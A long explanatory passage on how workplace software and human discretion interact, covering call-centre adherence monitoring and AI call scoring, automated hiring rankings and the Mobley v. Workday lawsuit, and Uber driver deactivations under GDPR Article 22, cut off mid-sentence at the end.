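Agents complain about how their schedule adherence is monitored. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the UK and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. Nick, who worked for the British telecoms company BT, said his adherence fell when a call ran over by three to five minutes, though he could not cut the customer off. He said it also fell if he started a ten o'clock break at 10:01.

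Some software separates minor breaches from serious ones. Under the rules in NICE's product guide *Real Time Adherence*, an agent on a break when she should be taking calls is in "severe" breach, but one making outgoing calls is not. The last 15 minutes of the late lunch would therefore appear to the team leader as a severe breach, even though a long call caused the delay.

Planners have a reason to care when agents are on the phone. If most customers ring at 12:40, an agent who took calls at 12:10 instead doesn't help them. Call Centre Helper, a trade site, gives an example in which three missing people cut everyone else's idle time between calls by a third, to just over 11%. A leader who is generous to one agent may therefore make the shift harder for the rest of the team. But an agent's adherence score doesn't show whether anyone waited longer because of her.

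### Excusing the minutes

A leader can correct for the late lunch by entering an exception, a change to the record that accounts for a departure from the schedule. If the exception moves the planned lunch to 12:15, all 480 minutes match and the agent's adherence is 100%.

Leaders cannot always do this alone. Outsource Accelerator, a site about outsourcing, puts late changes to planned activities under the team leader's authority, but treats overrunning meetings and unscheduled coaching as a separate category because the leader has not agreed them with the planners. A leader who takes an agent aside for ten minutes after an upsetting call may therefore have to explain the gap to the planning team to keep it from lowering the agent's score.

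Call centres do not seem to share a common rule about who audits exceptions. Planners are well placed to, since they keep the schedule and, according to NICE's *Making exceptions the exception* (2023), spend a lot of time entering exceptions by hand. More senior managers could also check them. AWS's *Schedule Adherence for agent productivity in Amazon Connect*, a guide to Amazon's call-centre software, describes a calendar of each agent's schedule breaches over the past 30 days.

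NICE argues that agents have learned to use exception codes to hide that they are avoiding work. The company sells scheduling software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the risk is real. If a team's adherence counts towards the leader's own evaluation, the leader has the same temptation as the Amazon managers who edited workers' hours.

An auditor can check some exceptions quite easily. An overrunning call leaves a recording, and a computer failure that stopped one agent for an hour should appear in the technical records. It is harder to check whether an agent needed ten minutes away from the phone after a customer shouted at her. An auditor who accepts only exceptions supported by records would push team leaders to refuse such breaks.

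### How software scores a call

Speech analytics software turns a recorded call into text and then analyses what each person said. The older method uses lists of words. In Genesys, a manager can search for phrases that the company considers rude, such as "calm down", and score words so that "perfect" might add points and "unacceptable" might subtract them. Christl describes a sample report in which the customer's words scored −30 and the agent's scored +27. The total is −3, so the call as a whole counts as negative even though the agent may have handled an angry customer well.

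Newer systems give the transcript to a large language model with a list of questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. The model answers yes or no to each one and writes coaching notes.

This makes it possible to score every call. People used to check only a few, and in many centres they checked less than 1%, according to CX Today's *Stop Flying Blind*. Small samples are unfair by chance alone. Suppose an agent follows the rules on 90% of her calls and a supervisor picks five of them at random each month. There is a 41% chance that she will have broken the rules on at least one of the five, and one is enough to bring her score down to 80%. If 800 of her calls were scored accurately, her score would usually be within about two percentage points of 90%.

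Scoring every call also limits how much a supervisor can skew an evaluation by choosing which calls to review. A team leader can no longer present a disliked agent's five worst calls as typical or protect a friend by picking the best.

### Errors that more calls do not remove

Random mistakes tend to even out over hundreds of calls, but consistent ones do not. According to the Genesys documentation, the software may not recognise some regional dialects reliably. If an agent's accent causes the software to miss the required greeting on one in ten calls, she will lose those points every month.

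Language models can also change their verdict on a call because of details that should not matter. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They made pairs of transcripts that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the agent's name or how formally she spoke, and found that yes-or-no verdicts changed at rates from 5.4% to 13.0%. All three work for Observe.AI, which sells quality assurance software of this kind.

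It reached 16.4% when the researchers told the model about the agent's past performance. An agent with a bad record could therefore get a worse score for the same call, which would make the record worse. Larger models were generally more consistent. Telling a model to be fair helped only a little.

A changed verdict shows that the model was inconsistent, but not which verdict was right. Some verdicts might also have changed if a model had judged the same transcript twice. The experiment did not test people, and human reviewers may be no better. A team leader who remembers an agent's bad month could be swayed just as easily. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the "consistent and unbiased results" that Webex (2026) advertises for its scoring product, though the researchers did not say they had tested that product.

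### From listening to explaining

Webex lets evaluators adjust a score, so an agent who thinks the software is wrong can ask for a review. The reviewer has to find out whether the software mistranscribed a word, applied a question that did not fit the call, or gave a score that reasonable people could dispute. Webex's evaluation forms allow a "not applicable" answer, which should prevent some of these disputes.

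Whether automatic scoring saves a leader time depends on how many scores agents dispute. Suppose a leader has 12 agents who each take 800 calls a month. Checking five calls per agent at ten minutes each takes ten hours. If software scores all 9,600 calls and gets 2% wrong, there will be 192 wrong scores. If the agents dispute half of them, the leader will spend 16 hours reviewing calls, six more than before. The other 96 errors will stay on the record, many of them probably for agents who don't like to complain. With an error rate of 1%, the reviews would take only eight hours.

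Agents also lose some slack. Rest of World interviewed Bahala, a call-centre worker in the Philippines whose previous employer had people check calls at random, so he could sometimes make a mistake or talk to a customer for longer unnoticed. At his new employer, the large outsourcing company Concentrix, AI programs judge every call and a manager sometimes double-checks. His supervisors may now have to decide whether to forgive mistakes that his old ones would have missed.

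A complete record can also help a manager who wants to get rid of someone. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada, says managers can now use AI transcripts to find every error a particular agent makes. They might target an agent who complained about working conditions or took a lot of leave. Even the best agents make mistakes, so a manager could build such a case against anyone, and O'Brady says arbitrators often don't recognise that the agent was targeted. A manager can still choose whose errors to pursue, even though scoring every call removes the choice of which calls to sample.

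### Managers who choose the figures

Interviews by Dencik and colleagues show how much this choice matters to agents. Rhys, at BT, said supervisors would "chop and change" what they monitored, and that a bored manager might suddenly start tracking a particular statistic. Other interviewees said some managers were lenient and others micromanaged, even though they used the same statistics. Sian had heard from someone senior in human resources that managers with a grudge against an employee would find a way to use the system against them.

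Supervisors do not freely choose what to focus on. Joe, a former supervisor at BT, said that general managers passed down whatever the directors were worried about, and supervisors then put all their effort into that. The priority changed every month. An agent might think a team leader's sudden interest in call length was a whim when it came from the directors.

The pressure can affect customers as well as agents. Grace, also at BT, recalled an older adviser who liked to listen to the customer before starting on the work. His cases took longer as a result, and the company eventually managed him out.

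These accounts are mostly one-sided. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts, trade unions and referrals, and only a few of the 34 interviewees had been supervisors. The interviews are good evidence that agents see large differences between managers, but weaker evidence of why managers act as they do. They also predate the wide use of language models to score calls.

### What unions and works councils change

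Surveys suggest that agents cope better with monitoring when managers use it to train them. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) analysed survey answers from 1,894 call-centre workers at six US employers. Agents who thought their union was effective tended to be less emotionally exhausted. The paper attributes part of this to fairer monitoring and to managers using the results more for training and development.

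All the workers surveyed had a union, so the survey compares stronger unions with weaker ones but doesn't cover workplaces without one. The measures also come from the agents' own answers, and exhausted agents may judge both their union and their manager more harshly.

Comparisons with non-union workplaces are less clear. The US research organisation Equitable Growth (2026) found that union workers across all industries were 33% more likely than non-union workers to report regular automated monitoring. They may be monitored more, or they may know more about the monitoring because their contracts require employers to disclose it.

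Few union contracts seem to cover automated management or surveillance. In a 2025 survey of 1,634 union members, 62% reported no such provision or did not know of one, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Among members of the Communications Workers of America, which represents many call-centre agents, 34.8% knew of at least one, but only 56 took part, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

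Where such rules exist, they can limit the team leader's options. Some of the union's contracts with telecoms companies and airlines restrict managers' ability to discipline agents over adherence or average call length. O'Brady knows of one agreement that forbids keyword searches of calls.

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have gone further. At Deutsche Telekom, managers may see performance data only for groups of at least five people. Agents can see their own figures and choose whether to share them, but a team leader may not ask for them. The agreements also regulate when leaders may listen to calls and for how long. A leader who sees that the group's calls have become longer has to talk to the agents to find out why.

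O'Brady says managers in the German and Italian cases his team studied often agreed with monitoring teams rather than individual agents, because it made work more professional and reduced the costs of unhealthy jobs. This is encouraging, but a leader who cannot see individual figures may take longer to notice an agent who is struggling and won't ask for help. A fair comparison would need similar call centres with and without a rule against individual monitoring, and measures of both customer service and agents' health.

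### The EU ban on inferring workers' emotions

Some software also tries to judge an agent's mood from her voice. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to employers as well as software makers and covers the whole employment relationship, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes call centres that use voice recognition to track employees' anger.

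The ban is narrower than it sounds. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face or way of typing, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists several uses that the European Commission considers to be outside it, and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* describes a concession for training. For a call centre, the position is roughly this:

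| Use of the software | Under the ban |
|---|---|
| Inferring an agent's anger from the sound of her voice, to monitor her | Prohibited |
| The same, for the agent's own training, with the results kept from human resources | Allowed under the Commission's guidelines |
| Inferring emotions from written text alone | Not covered |
| Detecting that an agent is tired | Not covered, as fatigue is a physical state |
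| Inferring a customer's anger from the customer's voice | Not covered |

The ban probably applies to software that uses an agent's pitch or volume to score emotion on a call, but probably not to software that transcribes the call and scores only the words, because the emotional judgement then comes from text. A team leader who sees a single "empathy" score may not be able to tell how it was calculated, so the company has to find out from the vendor.

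A company may also get round the ban by analysing customers' voices to track how angry they become, then comparing agents by the results. It would not be inferring anything about the agents' own feelings, but the comparison could be unfair to those who handle complaints.

The training concession is difficult to apply to team leaders, who often both coach and assess agents. A leader who has seen that an agent sounded irritated on 20 calls cannot easily forget it when deciding on the agent's bonus. Showing the results only to the agent would be safer. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a company that relies on the concession takes some legal risk.

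The ban covers only AI, so a team leader can still listen to a call and tell an agent that she sounded impatient. Scores that do not involve emotions may come under the Act's separate duties on human oversight.

### Coaching by software

Software now gives some of the advice that agents used to get from their team leaders. Webex's product suggests improvements after each conversation, and CX Today's *The Algorithm Never Blinks* describes systems that prompt agents through their headsets during the call. Much of this coaching is new, because a leader could never listen to every call.

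Companies that sell or use these tools generally report that the tools free leaders for better work. A presales consultant at the software company Enghouse Interactive told CX Today that team leaders now "spend their time resolving problems instead of finding them". TELUS Digital says that AI scores all its calls and that its supervisors have moved from administrative tasks to coaching. Neither account includes the hours leaders spent on each task before and after, and there seems to be little independent evidence on whether the tools have this effect.

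The savings are most plausible with new agents. In *Life as a contact centre team leader*, an article by Awaken, another software vendor, a leader describes high staff turnover as a "never-ending cycle" of breaking in new agents. Software can remind a new agent about a required statement as often as necessary, which would spare the leader some repetition.

O'Brady points out that chatbots now handle the simple questions, so agents get more of the complicated ones, often from customers the chatbot has already frustrated. More agents may then need to talk to someone after a bad call, which takes longer than reminding them to read out a statement. If the company uses the time saved by monitoring to give each leader a larger team, there may be nobody free to have that conversation.

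## Recruiters who work from automated rankings

Recruiters use software to choose among strangers, most of whom they never meet, whereas a call-centre team leader knows the agents whose scores she has to explain. Recruiters are usually free to ignore a ranking, but it determines whose applications they read, so they seldom see a reason to ignore it.

### From application to shortlist

Usually a recruiter, often in human resources, narrows the applicants to a shortlist, and a hiring manager, often the new employee's future supervisor, chooses from it. By then, software has usually processed every application several times.

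The ranking software first parses each application, extracting job titles, dates and skills from the résumé and entering them in a database. If it misreads an unusual layout, someone with ten years' experience may appear to have none. Next, the applicant's answers are checked against knock-out questions set by the employer, and a wrong answer ends the application automatically. Some of these questions are hard to object to, such as whether a truck driver has the right licence, but others exclude more people than anyone intended. For example, a five-year minimum rejects an applicant with four years and ten months of experience.

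The software then scores the remaining applicants. Candidate Skills Match, a feature sold by the HR software company Workday, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting. It rates the match as strong, good, fair or low (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). Once a system has sorted applicants by score, the recruiter starts reading at the top, picks a shortlist and passes it to the hiring manager.

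Software may also have helped write the standard applicants have to meet. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. One had Google's Gemini transcribe his conversation with the hiring manager about the job, then draft the interview questions and scoring rubrics. He said his team did not "have to do too much beyond that".

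### The applications nobody opens

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications in the automated ranking. She is free to open the rest, but at two minutes each, reading all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours, while the top 50 take an hour and 40 minutes. By stopping at 50, she has in effect rejected the other 950 applicants without reading their applications.

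The recruiter keeps full discretion over the top 50 candidates. If she turned down the software's top ten and invited the people ranked 41 to 50 instead, she would appear in a log as a recruiter who often overrides the system, but the person ranked 51st would be no better off.

She also can't tell from the top 50 what the ranking has missed. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well. Fifty applications picked at random would include about five of them. If the ranking puts 20 of them in the top 50, that is four times as many as a random pick would, and the recruiter will probably be pleased with it. The other 80 are among the 950 applications she never opened, and the 50 she did open would look the same if those 80 people had never applied.

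Recruiters look further down a ranking when it is shorter. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. In the paper's own data, the average job drew 2,404 applications, far too many for anyone to read.

### Managers who hired against a test

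The best-known evidence on overrides in hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), a study of 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. HR managers saw the colours but could still hire whomever they preferred. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after the firms introduced the test. The data from after the test's introduction also cover 400,000 applicants and 445 managers.

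The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. That is valuable because the typical worker in these jobs left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each green applicant left unhired when a manager hired a yellow one from the same pool, and for each green or yellow applicant left unhired when the manager hired a red one. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. For example, a manager with ten green and five yellow applicants who hires three greens and one yellow leaves seven greens unhired, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average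 rate in the data was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hires' stays were about 6% shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its hires about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th).

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether these managers had good reasons, such as an unusually weak group of greens that month, by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired later. Among those who had lost out to a red, greens stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive workers either, though output figures existed for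 only about a quarter of hires.

So managers seem to have made many exceptions out of bias or error, and not just because they had information the test did not capture. Even so, as with corrections to a staffing forecast, an exception improves the result when the manager's knowledge outweighs the error the manager adds, and for some managers it may have done so easily. The firms did not assign discretion at random. The data also leave out job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned the job down. These HR managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had less chance to find out when they were wrong than a shop supervisor who chooses her own team.

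### Choosing alongside a biased recommendation

An experiment at the University of Washington shows the danger of following the software most clearly. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. Including a fifth, unqualified man helped disguise the experiment's purpose and identify participants who were not paying attention.

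Anyone who picked three qualified people had to take two from one group and one from the other, which showed which group the participant favoured. The first round had no recommendations. In the next three, in random order, simulated AI recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real language models. For the eight high-status jobs, the results were:

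| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little.

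The design makes following the software look worse for the employer than it was, because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants had no better way to choose, and using the AI's advice to break ties did not lower the quality of the candidates they picked. The experiment does not show that they would have picked a clearly weaker candidate. But recruiters must often choose between very similar applicants near the bottom of a shortlist, so a bias that only breaks ties could still deprive one group of many interviews. Participants were also not professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience did not clearly resist the bias better.

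Participants may have made fewer biased choices when they first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. The University of Washington (2025) reported that bias dropped 13%, but the paper more cautiously describes this as a trend, and none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant. The trend also concerns choices that match racial stereotypes in general, so it does not show that people followed the AI any less.

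Scepticism about the software only sometimes protected participants from its bias. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, choices changed by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them.

### What recruiters do with the output

Nearly all the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed believed that they made the decisions. One used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, whom she could "almost blindly" move on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her filter had removed. A third attached AI summaries of his interviews to candidates' files. He said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts, so a hiring manager who had not heard the interview would usually rely on the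 software's summary of it.

A score can also help a manager overcome a doubt. One chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT had shortlisted her, and she did well on a take-home test, so the chief executive hired her and said it mattered that ChatGPT was "not biased". Surati and colleagues spoke only to people who already used generative AI, and recruited most of them by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn. The interviews therefore show how deference happens but not how common it is.

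Some recruiters had become suspicious of applications that fit too well. Applicants now use AI to match their résumés to the job posting, and one recruiter treated words in bold as a "yellow flag". Several fell back on gut instinct about who would suit the company. Language models, by contrast, seem to favor AI-written résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that models prefer résumés written by the same model. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the screening model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. An applicant may therefore need AI-written prose to get through screening, even though the recruiter might then hold it against her.

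Professional recruiters with time and a search tool of their own can correct a biased list to some extent. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for people to contact about a job. The software offered 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters skipped the list 37% of the time. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 would mean equal rates:

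| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the AI's list by recruiters who used it | 0.79 |
| Found by those same recruiters in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list and then did their own search had an overall ratio of 0.85, the best result of any complete method. The list itself may not explain the difference, because recruiters decided whether to use it for each vacancy, partly based on how hard the job looked. The ratio also compares everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job.

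Danish recruiters looked at about 106 résumés per vacancy, while the participants in Washington had four minutes and five résumés. This may be why the Danish recruiters corrected the software and the Washington participants copied it. Good software may also make people careless. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a better AI.

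Software can also collect the evidence and leave the judgement to people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review, summarises a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that compared AI and human interviewers across 53,660 randomly assigned applications. People made the final decision in both groups. With AI interviews, the offer rate rose by 12%, and 18% more applicants started work and stayed at least a month. The experiment covered one provider and one type of job, but it suggests that relying on software for part of the process need not make hiring worse.

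### A pattern across 156 employers

Even the most careful recruiter cannot see some effects of automated screening. Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games that measure traits such as risk-taking. The records cover almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

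The company used 555 models for these positions, which means many positions shared a model. It trained each model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and did not recommend anyone below 0.5. An employer influenced the model mainly by choosing the employees used to train it, so whoever chose them may have had more say over who got hired than any recruiter did afterwards.

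US guidelines treat a gap between racial groups as a warning sign if it is statistically significant and one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

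Averages can hide such gaps. Suppose an algorithm recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the combined rate is 50% for both groups, even though both jobs fail the test.

An employer could have found the gap in its own positions by comparing all its applicants, but a recruiter working from the recommended list could not make that comparison because she saw only those who had passed. She may not have known their race either, since the records lacked it for about 60% of applicants.

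Repeated rejection was even harder to notice. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3% (0.42⁴). This comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others, but the researchers' own calculation accounts for that and also finds more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, and the models often weighed them in similar ways. A recruiter at a bank who saw one "do not recommend" would not know that three other companies had received the same advice about that applicant, because only the vendor held records linking the recommendations.

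*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) counters that, if the number of jobs is fixed, firms sharing an algorithm changes which applicants end up without a job but not how many. The paper accepts that this no longer holds if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, because more people would then pass somewhere if firms used different algorithms. The pymetrics cut-off was fixed at 0.5, but passing it only brought an applicant to a recruiter's attention. The repeated rejections are well established, but their effect on total employment is therefore still unclear.

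Automated rankings could still do harm even if total employment stayed the same, since the same people would lose out each time. But Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs, or how hiring managers used the recommendations.

### Who decided, in Mobley v. Workday

The outcome of an American lawsuit depends partly on whether a software vendor can be held liable for hiring decisions made with its tools. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and that every one turned him down. He and other applicants are suing Workday for discrimination based on age, race, sex and disability. The federal court in San Francisco has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

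The court has ruled that the applicants may sue Workday as an agent of the employers. According to Strydom, the ruling covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening by criteria that an employer chose. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she also allowed the claims under Californian law to continue, because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

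On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the applicants' request for a full class action and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features. The court will hear the class-action request on 9 March 2027.

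If the software rates an applicant "low" and no recruiter opens the application, nobody at the employer has judged that applicant, although many recruiters say, as Workday does, that recruiters make the decisions. The employer's staff decided to switch on the feature and, later, where to stop reading the list. The rulings so far do not require the court to find a single decision-maker. Workday may be held responsible for its AI's ranking, while the employer remains responsible for a knock-out question it wrote itself.

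Applicants may find it hard to prove whether the software or a recruiter stopped them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the age-discrimination collective action. The court has also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers. Only an employer's records are likely to show whether a recruiter opened a particular application.

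### When to allow exceptions

The evidence against making exceptions to a ranking and the evidence against deferring to it can both be right because they concern different outcomes. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long people stayed in the job and did not examine race. A test might predict how long people stay very well and still recommend too few people from one group. Managers' exceptions can be biased too, for instance if managers favour applicants who share their hobbies. An employer that bans exceptions removes that bias but keeps any bias in the test and applies it to every applicant.

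For simple, high-volume jobs like those in the study, employers have a good case for limiting late exceptions, provided they check the ranking for each position, using data on everyone who applied. A recruiter cannot detect a biased ranking from one applicant, even if she has the authority to override it. The case for limits is weaker for skilled jobs, where a manager may learn things from an interview that no test has measured.

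Employers could also find out with little extra work what their rankings miss. Instead of opening the top 50 applications, the recruiter could open the top 45 and five drawn at random from the other 955, in mixed order and with the scores hidden. After 40 similar vacancies, she would have read 200 applications she would otherwise not have seen. If she shortlists 30% of the top group and 10% of the random one, the ranking is useful, but it still excludes about 95 applicants per vacancy whom she would have shortlisted.

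This would compare the ranking only with the recruiter's own judgement, which may also be biased. And 200 applications are too few to compare racial groups reliably, so the employer would still need to check all the applicants' scores.

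## Uber's deactivations and the human reviewers behind them

Uber drivers have no supervisor on hand who could excuse a bad week. When Uber suspects a driver of fraud, the staff who investigate may work in another country. Like recruiters, they judge strangers mostly from information they see in software. But unlike job applicants, drivers already earn their living through Uber's app, and European law limits Uber's freedom to deactivate them unless a person takes a real part in the decision.

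### From a fraud signal to a final message

The best evidence on how a deactivation worked comes from a case that four drivers brought in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after losing their accounts over alleged fraud. According to Uber's account, summarized in the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (Van Helden, 2021) reports that Uber suspected some drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to see which rides paid more before accepting one.

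One rule compared a driver's completed rides with the cancellations that had earned him a fee. Too many paid cancellations in a short time triggered a signal, but the signal didn't show why the rides were cancelled. A driver waiting outside a concert hall might collect 12 cancellation fees in an evening because passengers find a taxi first. A driver who books and cancels his own rides could have the same total. A reviewer might tell them apart by checking whether the cancellations came from 12 regular customers or one new account, but sometimes only the driver can explain what happened.

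When its software flagged a driver, Uber could block the account temporarily while its risk team investigated. Under the team's protocols, staff had to examine other facts as well as the software's information, and two employees had to agree before Uber removed a driver permanently. The team worked in Krakow, Poland, while the drivers worked in Britain and Portugal.

Uber then sent each driver a message saying that it had deactivated the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the four messages did not say what the driver had done. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) quotes an August 2020 email in which Uber told one driver that it might also notify the police. Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers' case and says they had no way to appeal the deactivations.

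Uber removed drivers for low ratings. Passengers gave the ratings and software averaged them, so a driver could lose work without anyone at Uber having judged his driving.

### What "solely" means in Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similarly significant degree. Losing an Uber account easily has such effects, because it ends both the contract and the income. So the deactivation cases have mostly been about whether the decisions were solely automated.

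A company can make such decisions automatically if the person has explicitly consented, if a law allows it, or if automation is necessary for a contract with that person. If the company relies on consent or the contract, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Offering an appeal to a human does not by itself make a prohibited decision lawful, though it can make a permitted one fairer.

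Article 22 does not apply if a person has really decided, which gives companies a strong reason to say that somebody reviewed the case. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that European data protection authorities still count decisions as fully automated if employees rubber-stamp the software's decisions.

The word "solely" also affects what a driver can find out. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to decisions covered by Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that reading because an algorithm may be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for this information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully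 automated.

Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a real reviewer has to explain less about its software to the driver. That seems reasonable if the reviewer can explain the decision instead, but not if the only explanation the driver gets is the word "fraud". The driver can still ask for the personal data behind the decision, a separate right that applies whether or not the decision was automated.

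The software's output may sometimes itself be the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. Zwenne (2024) notes in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* that the court treated the score as an automated decision if another company mainly relied on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which companies must obey even if nobody complains.

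### The court that believed Uber

Drivers first won in Amsterdam in February 2021, when a court ruled for six of them in Uber's absence. The court annulled what it called Uber's automated decisions, according to *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). Uber said it had not known about the case and would contest the judgment. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told ITV News that bailiffs had served the papers at Uber's headquarters (*Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). Because the court had not heard Uber's account, the judgment is poor evidence of what Uber's reviewers did.

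On 11 March 2021, the same court decided the case of the four drivers. This time Uber described its risk team, its protocols and the rule that two employees had to agree. The court concluded that there had been "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the claim that the decisions were automated.

Gellert and colleagues explain that the court accepted Uber's account because the drivers did not contest it. Under Dutch civil procedure, a statement that the other side does not contest counts as proven, so the court did not test whether the reviewers worked as Uber said. Gellert and colleagues still call the case clear-cut because a whole team made the decisions.

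The drivers could hardly have known what happened in the Krakow office. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports their organisations' complaint that drivers had to show a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation. The ruling did help two of the four drivers, whom Uber had not told what they were supposed to have done. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling, says Uber had to show them the personal data behind its decision.

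The court also ruled on Ola, a ride-hailing company based in India whose drivers in Britain had sued it. When Ola's system classified a ride as invalid, it automatically penalized the driver financially. The court found that these penalties fell under Article 22 and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for them. The case was simpler than Uber's because Ola had no team reviewing the penalties.

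### What Uber did not show on appeal

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. Zwenne quotes the court's reasoning. The drivers still had to prove that the decisions were solely automated, but Uber had a heavier duty than usual to support its denial with facts, because it held most of the information about its reviewers.

Uber did not meet that duty. Worker Info Exchange quotes the court as finding that Uber had not shown the human role to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Several pieces of evidence were missing:

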